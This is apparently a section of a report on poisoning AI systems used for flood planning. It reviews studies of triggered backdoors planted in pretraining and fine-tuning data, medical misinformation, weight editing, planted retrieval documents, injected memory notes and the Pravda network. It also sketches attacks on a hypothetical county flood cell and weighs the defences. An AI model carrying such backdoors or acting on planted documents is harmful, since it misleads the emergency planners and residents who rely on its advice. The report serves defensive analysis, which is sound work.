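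The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

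The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. The share of the training data follows by division:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Poisoned tokens per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 70 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 35 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 10.5 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 3 |
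| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.6 |

The share falls more than 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the attack worked about equally well throughout. One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the other, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A supplier whose fine-tuning data includes bad records therefore can't count on adding good ones to solve the problem.

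The gibberish in this experiment is far from corrupted planning advice, because nobody in the flood cell would act on it. An attacker might use such a backdoor to disable the assistant at the height of a flood, but the cell would know it had lost the tool and could turn to its written plan. Biasing the advice is harder, because the model has to remain fluent, answer everything else correctly and shift one ranking by a believable amount. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

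### Whether the poison survives later training

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

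The backdoor survived post-training. One type of trigger was ordinary text, a folder name containing the targeted company's name, which the company's own computers would supply. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. The figure was 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages did not remove the backdoor. The backdoor was also stronger in larger models, and the smallest reached only 13.1 percent. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model reached 10.5 percent.

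An attacker doesn't have to sneak a backdoor's trigger into a live input if the trigger already appears in routine inputs, and this removes one of the main difficulties of the attack. A planning model could in principle carry a backdoor that responds to the name of one bridge. The name would come up every night in that bridge's county but hardly ever in the supplier's tests for other customers.

However, the headline figure counts a prompt as a success if even one of 32 attempts works. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, although the true rate may be much higher. An attacker who wants to run one command can wait for a lucky attempt, but misleading planners takes more consistency, because an assistant that ranks the hill road first in one update and third in the next gives planners reason to question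 it.

Hu and colleagues also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. They report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent of their data, so the 0.1 percent behind the main result is roughly half a million documents. With 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. They did not try the more effective trigger at that level. The malicious command was also always the same, and they leave open whether a behaviour that adapts to the situation would be as persistent.

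The closest evidence on biased advice comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted short texts, without a trigger, that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, for reasons like safety or cost. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to two answers that differed only in which company they praised. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 52.5 percent of the time. Poison amounting to 0.001 percent of the training tokens raised this to 63.7 percent, and 0.1 percent raised it to 71.5 percent.

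These results also fit the finding that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a 0.1 percent poisoning rate and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent each received between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens. The two models' preferences moved by similar amounts, 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively.

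But most of the bias disappeared once the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In the largest model, the shift fell from between 11 and 19 points to between 2 and 3. Each score was based on 20 test questions per pair of companies, so a difference that small may be mostly noise. Larger models also kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor.

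The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Hu and colleagues used a large and varied set of poisoned documents, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each test. Counting any success in 32 attempts also picks up rare behaviour that an average preference score would hide. The trigger may matter most. Clean post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where the bias appeared, but it contains nothing that contradicts a response to a trigger it never includes. If that explanation is right, a planning assistant is more exposed to a hidden rule about one named place than to a general prejudice, such as one against evacuating by road. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

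### False medical facts and mislabelled tanks

In a medical example, the corrupted output is a plausible falsehood. Alber, Yang and colleagues described a simulated attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They placed false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, identifies the dataset as the Pile. One of the falsehoods came from an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

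In one study of medical misinformation, corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The most widely used open tests of medical knowledge did not reveal which models had been trained on the misinformation. NYU Langone's account also says that the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. This seems unlikely for GPT-4, because outsiders can't repeat its pretraining. AHRQ's account, which says that the researchers poisoned a dataset, is more plausible.

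This study is more worrying for planners than the gibberish experiment, because a false medical claim can look like any other advice. A hospital that chose its assistant by test scores could choose a poisoned one. TechSpot pointed out that the finding also applies to false medical claims already online that people wrote without AI in mind. These have the same effect as an attacker's claims, so a developer who cleans the data to guard against one gets some protection against the other.

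Poisoning has so far worked least well against military image recognition. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images "military truck". If the attack worked, an enemy could fix the same patch to a tank and have the software report a truck.

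The attack required poisoning a large share of the training images. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the patch fooled the software at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent poisoned, it fooled the software up to 52 percent of the time, but the software's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop any competent test would have exposed. The poisoned models also called many unpatched vehicles trucks, sometimes as often as patched ones, so the wrong training labels may have caused most of the errors, with the patch contributing little.

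Forty percent is a far larger share than 0.00016 percent, but in this small dataset it means fewer than 600 images. An attacker could easily hide that many in a web-scale collection, but would struggle to do so in a small one that a defence ministry had assembled by hand. Liezenga and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from the result. Attacks on simpler image classifiers already work with less poisoned data and no mislabelling, and someone may adapt them to object detection.

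### Routes into the training data

In their 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of replacing the content at web addresses listed in a training set. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 images, this way for about $60.

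Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data. Developers use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit made shortly before a snapshot can enter the data even if a volunteer soon corrects it. Souly and colleagues cite this estimate and calculate that the altered text would make up about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open training set. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of some newer collections, such as Dolma 3, where it accounts for 0.067 percent of the documents.

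Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at public comment sections. They broke the route into steps and measured each:

- About 3.4 percent of the 181,857 web pages they scanned had comments.
- When they replaced real comments with their own text in stored copies of pages, 71.9 percent of the replacements survived the software that extracts plain text.
- Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5 percent of what remained.

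Multiplied together, these figures mean about 0.13 percent of attempts would end up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for a person but feasible for automated software. Placing text in online advertisements didn't work, because crawlers don't save it.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so spam protection might stop many comments that their method counts as possible. But an attacker who studied a particular developer's filters could probably do better than average. The target of 250 documents is also uncertain. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, whereas the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 full documents. If the effect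 depends on the total number of tokens, the attacker would need more than 30 times as many comments.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller and more private than web data, but each record in them has more influence on the model. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave a chosen phrase negative associations. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes another attack that raised the rate of negative answers from 0 to 40 percent by poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data. An assistant that associated the valley road with bad outcomes would come close to what the county's attacker wants.

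To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs access to it. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, and a dishonest labeller could change records in the course of normal work. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning. Random checks give the supplier a good chance of finding such changes. If a labeller falsifies 20 records and a second person labels a random tenth of the archive again, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one false record gets checked, for about 10 percent more labelling work. A single mismatch may look like an honest mistake, however, so the supplier also has to examine that labeller's other records.

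An attacker can alter a shared model directly, without touching its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) showed that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights could insert incorrect medical facts. The researchers checked 1,025 such facts, and the model still did well on other medical tasks. An attacker who altered a popular free model this way would have to persuade a supplier to download the altered copy. Liezenga and colleagues explain that military developers build on ready-made models despite such risks because training one from scratch takes too long and is sometimes impossible.

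Logged decisions are the least studied of these routes. If suppliers retrain their models on operational data, as Kiribuchi and colleagues assume, a bridge closure faked during a real flood can become training data for next year's model. A county might log only a dozen serious floods in ten years, so three corrupted nights would be a quarter of the record. With so few nights, the duty officer could also check them all by hand before anyone trains a model on them.

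None of these experiments involved a working planning assistant. Together they show that a determined attacker could probably get corrupted text into a large model's pretraining data, but they are much weaker evidence that the text would still bias a specific recommendation after post-training and fine-tuning. An attacker targeting a particular county would have a more direct route through the supplier's own records than through the web.

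### What defences catch and what they cost

Ordinary filtering removes most planted comments, although it is not designed to target them. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with natural ones. The filters discard poor writing, but poisoned text can be well written. Hu and colleagues made the same point about their documents, which read like routine technical prose.

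A better filter would make the attack harder but not impossible. If an extra filter caught 90 percent of the poison, the attacker would need about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. If it caught 99 percent, the attacker would need 19 million. Automated posting on that scale would be much harder to hide from the companies that run comment software, and WordPress alone accounts for 85 percent of the pages with comments.

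Filters designed to detect poisoned images work well when the defender knows roughly what to look for. Liezenga and colleagues built one that flags unusual areas in an image. On their military images it scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of clean and poisoned images. It needed 99 hand-checked images and took little computing time, whereas a competing method would have needed more than a week to process the two larger civilian datasets in full. But the filter barely beat guesswork on very small patches, and the tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, although real poison would be much rarer. If a filter wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean images in a collection of a million, staff would have to sort through about 50,000 false alarms to find a few hundred poisoned images.

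*Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes a newer defence against poisoning, which is to rewrite the training text with another language model. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed strange strings, such as those meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false beliefs survived, because a good rewrite preserves the meaning of the text. For planning systems, the false beliefs are the more dangerous of the two attacks, and rewriting would leave most of them in place.

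Provenance checks work without judging the content. A developer can store a digital fingerprint of each file when compiling a list and reject any file that has changed by the time of download. This would stop the $60 attack on LAION, but it would also reject files that changed for innocent reasons. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Such checks cost little compared with retraining a model, but they only work if someone kept the records, and a supplier that downloads a finished model seldom has them.

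Testing the finished model is the weakest of the common safeguards. The poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 percent on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3 percent for clean ones, and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. In the medical study, tests of knowledge also failed to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find it only by chance. Audits are more promising against a general bias, which ordinary questions can reveal. If its flood records are clean, the county could give its assistant a hundred past floods with known outcomes and check whether it ranks the valley road lower than the records justify.

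Since none of this guarantees a clean model, several researchers recommend checking what the model does in use. Hu and colleagues favour screening an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. Oermann's team built a screen that compares medical answers with a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. According to NYU Langone, the screen caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation and can run on ordinary computers. It missed about one-twelfth of that content, and NYU Langone's account doesn't include a false alarm rate.

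Such a screen suits medicine because many medical claims either appear in the database or contradict it. Advice like "Take the hill road tonight" can't be checked this way because it depends on tonight's water level and how many people need coaches. The flood cell could check the facts behind the advice that a database can hold, such as each shelter's height above the river, and leave the ranking to human judgement. Output checks would also help when a sound model has looked up a false document. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools already in use, hidden instructions in retrieved material are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

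## Do planted documents and coordinated stories change the advice?

An assistant with a sound model can still give bad advice if it looks up a false document. Corrupted training data has to be in place long before anyone uses the model, whereas a document planted in the county's library this afternoon could change tonight's ranking of the roads. If someone finds and deletes the document, the effect ends unless the assistant has stored the claim elsewhere.

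### How a planted document reaches the answer

Retrieval takes four steps. Suppose the duty officer asks whether coaches can use the bridge road. The assistant first turns the question into one or more search queries. Search software then ranks the passages in the library by how well they match. Older software counts shared words, while newer software converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists, and looks for the lists closest to the query's. Next, the assistant copies the top few passages into the model's input with the question. Finally, the model writes an answer based on them.

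Once in the library, a planted document has to be found, which means ranking among the few passages that the model receives. It also has to be believed, which here means only that the model bases its answer on it rather than on the other passages or its training. The attacker's chance of success is the product of the two:

> P(answer changes) = P(found) × P(believed, if found)

Search software often returns forged documents because it ranks passages by relevance and can't tell whether they are true. A forged one-page notice about coaches on the bridge may match the duty officer's question much more closely than a genuine sixty-page inspection report that mentions the weight limit once. The model is also likely to treat the notice as true, because developers usually want models to rely on the documents they retrieve. A model that kept rejecting those documents would be of little use.

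*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the first attack of this kind. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages it looks up. The researchers planted five texts for each question in a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the answer they wanted 90 percent of the time. The size of the database gave little protection because the planted texts competed only with the genuine passages on the same subject.

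However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) noted that this attack works only if planted texts outnumber correct ones among the passages retrieved. If three of the five passages the model receives are genuine reports that the bridge is sound, two forgeries would probably fail. The danger is therefore greatest on subjects where the library holds at most one genuine document. The paper also proposes a more practical attack, so a majority of genuine passages may not be enough protection.

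### A test with research agents

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested newer systems in a more realistic setting, using AI agents that carry out a task in many steps and can search for material themselves. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers gave each agent a research question and watched whether it would pick up a falsified dataset that the question did not mention.

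The questions covered five contested topics, including hiring discrimination, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, one researcher made two false versions of real data, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. The Philadelphia data ended in 2018, for example, so the researcher added invented records up to 2024. Every version came with a misleading description file. A different researcher wrote the questions independently, in three wordings that ranged from one neutral sentence to a detailed request for critical analysis.

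To keep the false data off the public internet, the team used private repositories on four data-sharing sites and made them look public to the agents. They did 450 runs, testing each combination of three agents, five topics, two versions and three wordings five times.

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.2 percent of runs. In 49.6 percent of all runs, or about 59 percent of those in which they downloaded it, they reported false findings from it without any caveat. Data that contradicted the real finding worked about as well as data that exaggerated it, which suggests that an attacker could push the conclusion in either direction. Codex was the most resistant, with 31 percent of its runs fully corrupted, compared with 55 percent for Claude and 62 percent for Gemini.

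The agents flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs (6 percent). They blamed poor methods or reporting errors in 23 of these and recognised deliberate manipulation in only four.

Much of the apparent resistance came from agents not finding the data. The attack failed completely in 183 runs, and in 71 of those the agent had never downloaded the false dataset. Some agents searched so broadly that the dataset got lost among other results, and others searched so narrowly that they excluded it. In at least 85 more runs, the agent had the data and didn't flag it, but still didn't pass on the false findings. Agents sometimes dropped the data because it lacked peer review, but more often because it didn't suit the analysis they had chosen. An attacker could overcome many of these obstacles with a better title or a larger dataset.

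A more critical question did reduce false conclusions, from 61 percent of runs with the shortest wording to 27 percent with the most critical. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this to retrieval, but judging by their figures, that appears to be the smaller part. The share of runs in which the agent downloaded the data fell only from 91 to 77 percent, while the share of those runs with a false conclusion fell from about 68 to 35 percent. The critical wording probably made agents choosier about data in general, since it did not make them reliably better at spotting a fake.

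True documents did not always correct false ones. Some agents retrieved both the genuine dataset and the false one, then questioned the genuine one because the false one's description included a claim that the genuine data were flawed. Another agent stated that the false dataset belonged to a pre-registered study, though the files contained no such claim.

The test is a limited guide to planning. All five topics are publicly disputed, and a surprising result is easier to accept on such topics than in an established field. The researchers also told the agents to start their search with a tool that covered the four sites, although spot checks showed that agents also looked for datasets without that instruction. An AI model scored the results, and it agreed closely with a human on a sample of 45 runs.

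### Preferences planted in memory

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred format or current projects. A false note can affect later answers without having to rank well in a search each time. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already trying to plant such notes to promote themselves. Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services.

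The links were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Free software made such buttons easy to add to a website.

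These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how much their later advice changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Still, the post shows that many ordinary companies tried the method, and a hostile state could use it too.

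The main difficulty for planners is the delay. The flood cell's public-information specialist might click such a button on a local news site in March and get biased advice in November. Microsoft also warns that an assistant may extend its trust in a site to comments posted there, so it could give more weight to a reader's false claim about a shelter. The cell could clear the assistant's memory before every shift, but would then have to re-enter useful notes, such as which shelters have wheelchair ramps.

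### The Pravda network

Coordinated narrative insertion makes a story more likely to be found by placing it where many different queries will reach it. It may also make the story look well supported, depending on how the model weighs agreeing reports.

The Pravda network is the best-known example. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described it as 150 websites, about 40 of them in Russian with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* reported that by 2025 the network had grown to 370 sites and about six million articles a year.

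The German broadcaster NDR studied the German edition. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that this edition published more than 800,000 articles in three years and took 80 percent of its sources from channels on the messaging app Telegram. That averages more than 700 articles a day, although the rate in June 2026 was only about 100.

The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. So much text for so few readers suggests that people aren't the main audience. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the suspected purpose "LLM grooming", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. "LLM grooming" covers text meant for training large language models (LLMs) and text meant for their live searches. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan,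 an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Dougan's boast is evidence of intent, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. The effect on chatbots' answers has proved difficult to measure.

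### Conflicting measurements

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. The following month, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claims. Tests in 2026 have produced an even wider range of results.

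Pplware reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots on five Pravda stories in January 2026, and that they repeated the stories as true in half of the cases. With so few stories, each one accounts for a fifth of the score. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard in July, in which six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

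The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, created in 2021. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu* reports that 16.6 percent of answers served the propaganda's purpose, while 52 percent rejected it. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the sample at 3,000 answers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figure, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeating contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers.

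| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda stories | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow questions and three on widely debunked claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, reported by Pplware | Five Pravda stories | Repeating the story as true | 50% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent stories from three countries | Failing to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
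| Demos, July 2026, reported by Jauns.lv | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap arises because the 70 percent figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned against it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. That is about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of all Mistral's, which is much closer to the other results.

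NPR used a stricter standard, counting an answer as a debunk only if it began correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. In one answer that failed this test, Meta AI treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as genuine, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Refusals complicate the comparison further because they leave a planner without help but don't give false advice. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

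NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of news questions that chatbots answered falsely rose from 18 to 35 percent. But beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* notes that refusals fell from 31 percent to zero over the same period, as chatbots began to search the live web. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share therefore rose much less, from about 26 to 35 percent.

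The choice of topic matters at least as much. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 of the 320 answers to the ten narrow questions, or about 11 percent, and in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Most of the answers with links did not support the claims.

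The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose questions about data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that appeared on Russian state-aligned sites but had no mainstream coverage. The Index asked Mistral this eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. A planner who asked only once could have got any of these answers.

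The wording of a question can also push a model towards a false claim. Nukta reports that six chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, when asked "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", repeated the false claim that he had. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), the appendix to the study by Alyukov and colleagues, lists no Pravda links for the neutral question of whether he had banned it. The comparison is only suggestive, because one test counted repeated claims and the other counted links.

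But leading questions don't always work. When NPR's partners asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected them. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that tests models on 14 propaganda narratives, using neutral, biased and manipulative questions. Claude models took the top places among the 60 tested, but a Claude model also did the scoring, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

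The language of a question can also change the answer. Microsoft's Copilot correctly rejected a false story about a Danish student killed in Ukraine when asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian, according to Pplware. Fact-checkers publish less in smaller languages, so a claim can fall into a data void in one language but not another.

These differences make the dispute between "grooming" and data voids less stark. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a shortage of good sources explains most references to Pravda sites, and they found little evidence of successful manipulation. But an adversary who publishes the only article on a subject is exploiting a data void, and the researchers note that someone can create a void artificially. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can exploit a void by spreading through fringe outlets until AI systems summarise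 it.

Volume alone seems to achieve much less. Planted stories seem to matter mostly where reliable coverage is thin. NDR found the Pravda network cited in only two of 30 queries, Centrum.cz reports. NewsGuard's European head, Chine Labbé, told France 24 that chatbots favour the most widespread information over the most reliable, but that alone would not explain why six million articles a year left answers about the monastery unchanged.

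That is less reassuring for planners than for someone asking a chatbot about a famous event. Google objected that queries like those in NPR's test are rare, but the flood cell's questions are rarer still, and few reliable sources will have written about the state of one country road at two in the morning.

### Three attacks on the flood cell

Suppose an attacker wants the county to send people to the sports hall, which is on low ground, instead of the school. One planted document might be enough, such as a notice on a local news site that the assistant searches, saying the school is closed until spring for asbestos removal. The assistant would probably find the notice, because few other documents cover the school's current state. The county flood plan lists the school as a shelter, but it is two years old, and a model could easily give more weight to the newer source.

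A coordinated version puts the story on a dozen pages. One mentions the closed car park, another the contractor and a third the cancelled school buses, so the assistant finds the story through many different queries. The copies could also make up most of the retrieved passages and crowd out the flood plan. Honest reporting offers little protection, because newspapers don't report simply that a school is open.

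A false reading in a spoofed live feed doesn't have to turn up in a search, because the assistant reads every river gauge at each update. It only has to be believed. An attacker who can send readings in the name of the valley-road gauge could report water on the road while it is still dry. The assistant would then drop the fastest route and recommend the slower bridge road.

A crude attack might show half a metre of water appearing in ten minutes while the gauges upstream stay level. A more careful one would add five centimetres at every update, reaching 30 centimetres after an hour, and would look more like a real flood. None of the chatbot tests involved sensor data, so their percentages don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

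### What the defences cost

An allow-list limits retrieval to approved sources. The flood cell could admit only the road authority, the weather service, the police and the shelter managers, which would block the asbestos story. It would also block a resident's photo of a tree across the valley road, which might arrive an hour before any official knew about the tree. In fast-moving emergencies, losing reports like this could do more harm than the false stories would.

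An exclusion list keeps more sources by barring only known offenders, but its benefit is uncertain. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 barred sites and compared 34 answers with and without it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 with it, which is too close to show any effect. Barring a site leaves the data void in place, so the model may find the same claim on another site.

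NewsGuard reports a far better result from filtering with two of its own datasets. It says the filtering "completely eliminated" false claims in answers about Russian influence operations, while the top ten chatbots gave disinformation in one of every five responses to the same questions. But the company was testing its own data on stories already known to be false, and such a filter can't be expected to work as well on an hour-old story about a county school.

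Even approved sources can pass on planted material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Anyone using a list of approved sources that includes Wikipedia would therefore also need to check what its articles cite.

Digital signatures address the spoofed gauge more directly. The gauge attaches to each reading a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the assistant rejects readings without a valid code. This prevents an outsider without the key from sending data in the gauge's name. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a reading is true, because someone who steals the key or tampers with the gauge can still produce signed false readings. Older gauges may be unable to sign readings, so rejecting all unsigned readings would leave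 stretches of the river without data until the county replaced those gauges.

Documents can also be signed. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify datasets as real, because download counts and other signs of popularity are easy to fake. For the cell, signing would work well for notices from the school or the road authority. Residents can't be expected to sign their posts, so the cell would have to treat those posts as unconfirmed leads or do without them.

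Cross-checking compares a claim with evidence that the attacker would have to falsify separately. If the valley-road gauge shows rising water while the road sensor still counts cars and the gauges upstream are steady, at least one of them is wrong. This works only where sensors overlap, and a quiet hill road may have none. A tight threshold for flagging disagreement would catch the slow forgery but raise false alarms when debris or local rain affects one gauge. A rule that ignores any lone reading could hide a real levee breach in the minutes when only the nearest gauge shows it.

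Gyevnár and colleagues tested a five-part provenance audit for documents and datasets. The agents looked for credible papers that used the data, examined its apparent popularity, searched for statistical oddities, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone had manipulated it. In 150 runs with the audit, no false finding reached the final write-up without a caveat or warning, and agents flagged the false data 77 percent of the time. Only telling the agents to act as rigorous, critical scientists worked less well, leaving 17 percent of runs fully corrupted.

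Comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent would rate the data as high-risk. This is encouraging for planners, who can often check a document against gauge records or maps. The audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in only three cases. But the attackers in this test had not designed their data to pass the audit, and a prepared attacker could plant several false datasets that agree with each other. The agents also still used the false data in 40 percent of runs, though with caveats or warnings.

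The assistant updates its rankings every ten minutes, so running five checks on every reading would be impractical. The cell could run them only on new library documents and on any item that changes the top-ranked road or shelter.

Displaying provenance excludes no sources, so its main drawback is the staff time and attention it takes. The display has to show the sources the model actually used, and links alone don't guarantee that. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out its sources. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited pages.

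In its answer about Volnoye, Claude named the Russian defence ministry as the origin of the claim. It also said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. A useful display could put a similar note beside the shelter ranking, so that the flood cell would know the school's closure was reported only on one news page posted that day, with nothing from the school itself. One of the specialists could then phone the school's caretaker before the coaches leave.

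## Do AI systems mistake repetition for independent agreement?

When an AI assistant finds twelve web pages saying that a school is closed, it has twelve separate pieces of evidence only if the writers learned of the closure independently, so that one writer's mistake would not cause another's. If they all relied on the same source, the assistant has one piece of evidence, though the pages can look the same in both cases.

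### What agreement is worth

Suppose the duty officer puts the chance that the bridge road is closed at 10 percent. Reports of a closure then arrive, and each is three times likelier to appear if the road is closed than if it is open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to use with odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and every independent report multiplies the odds by three:

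> odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

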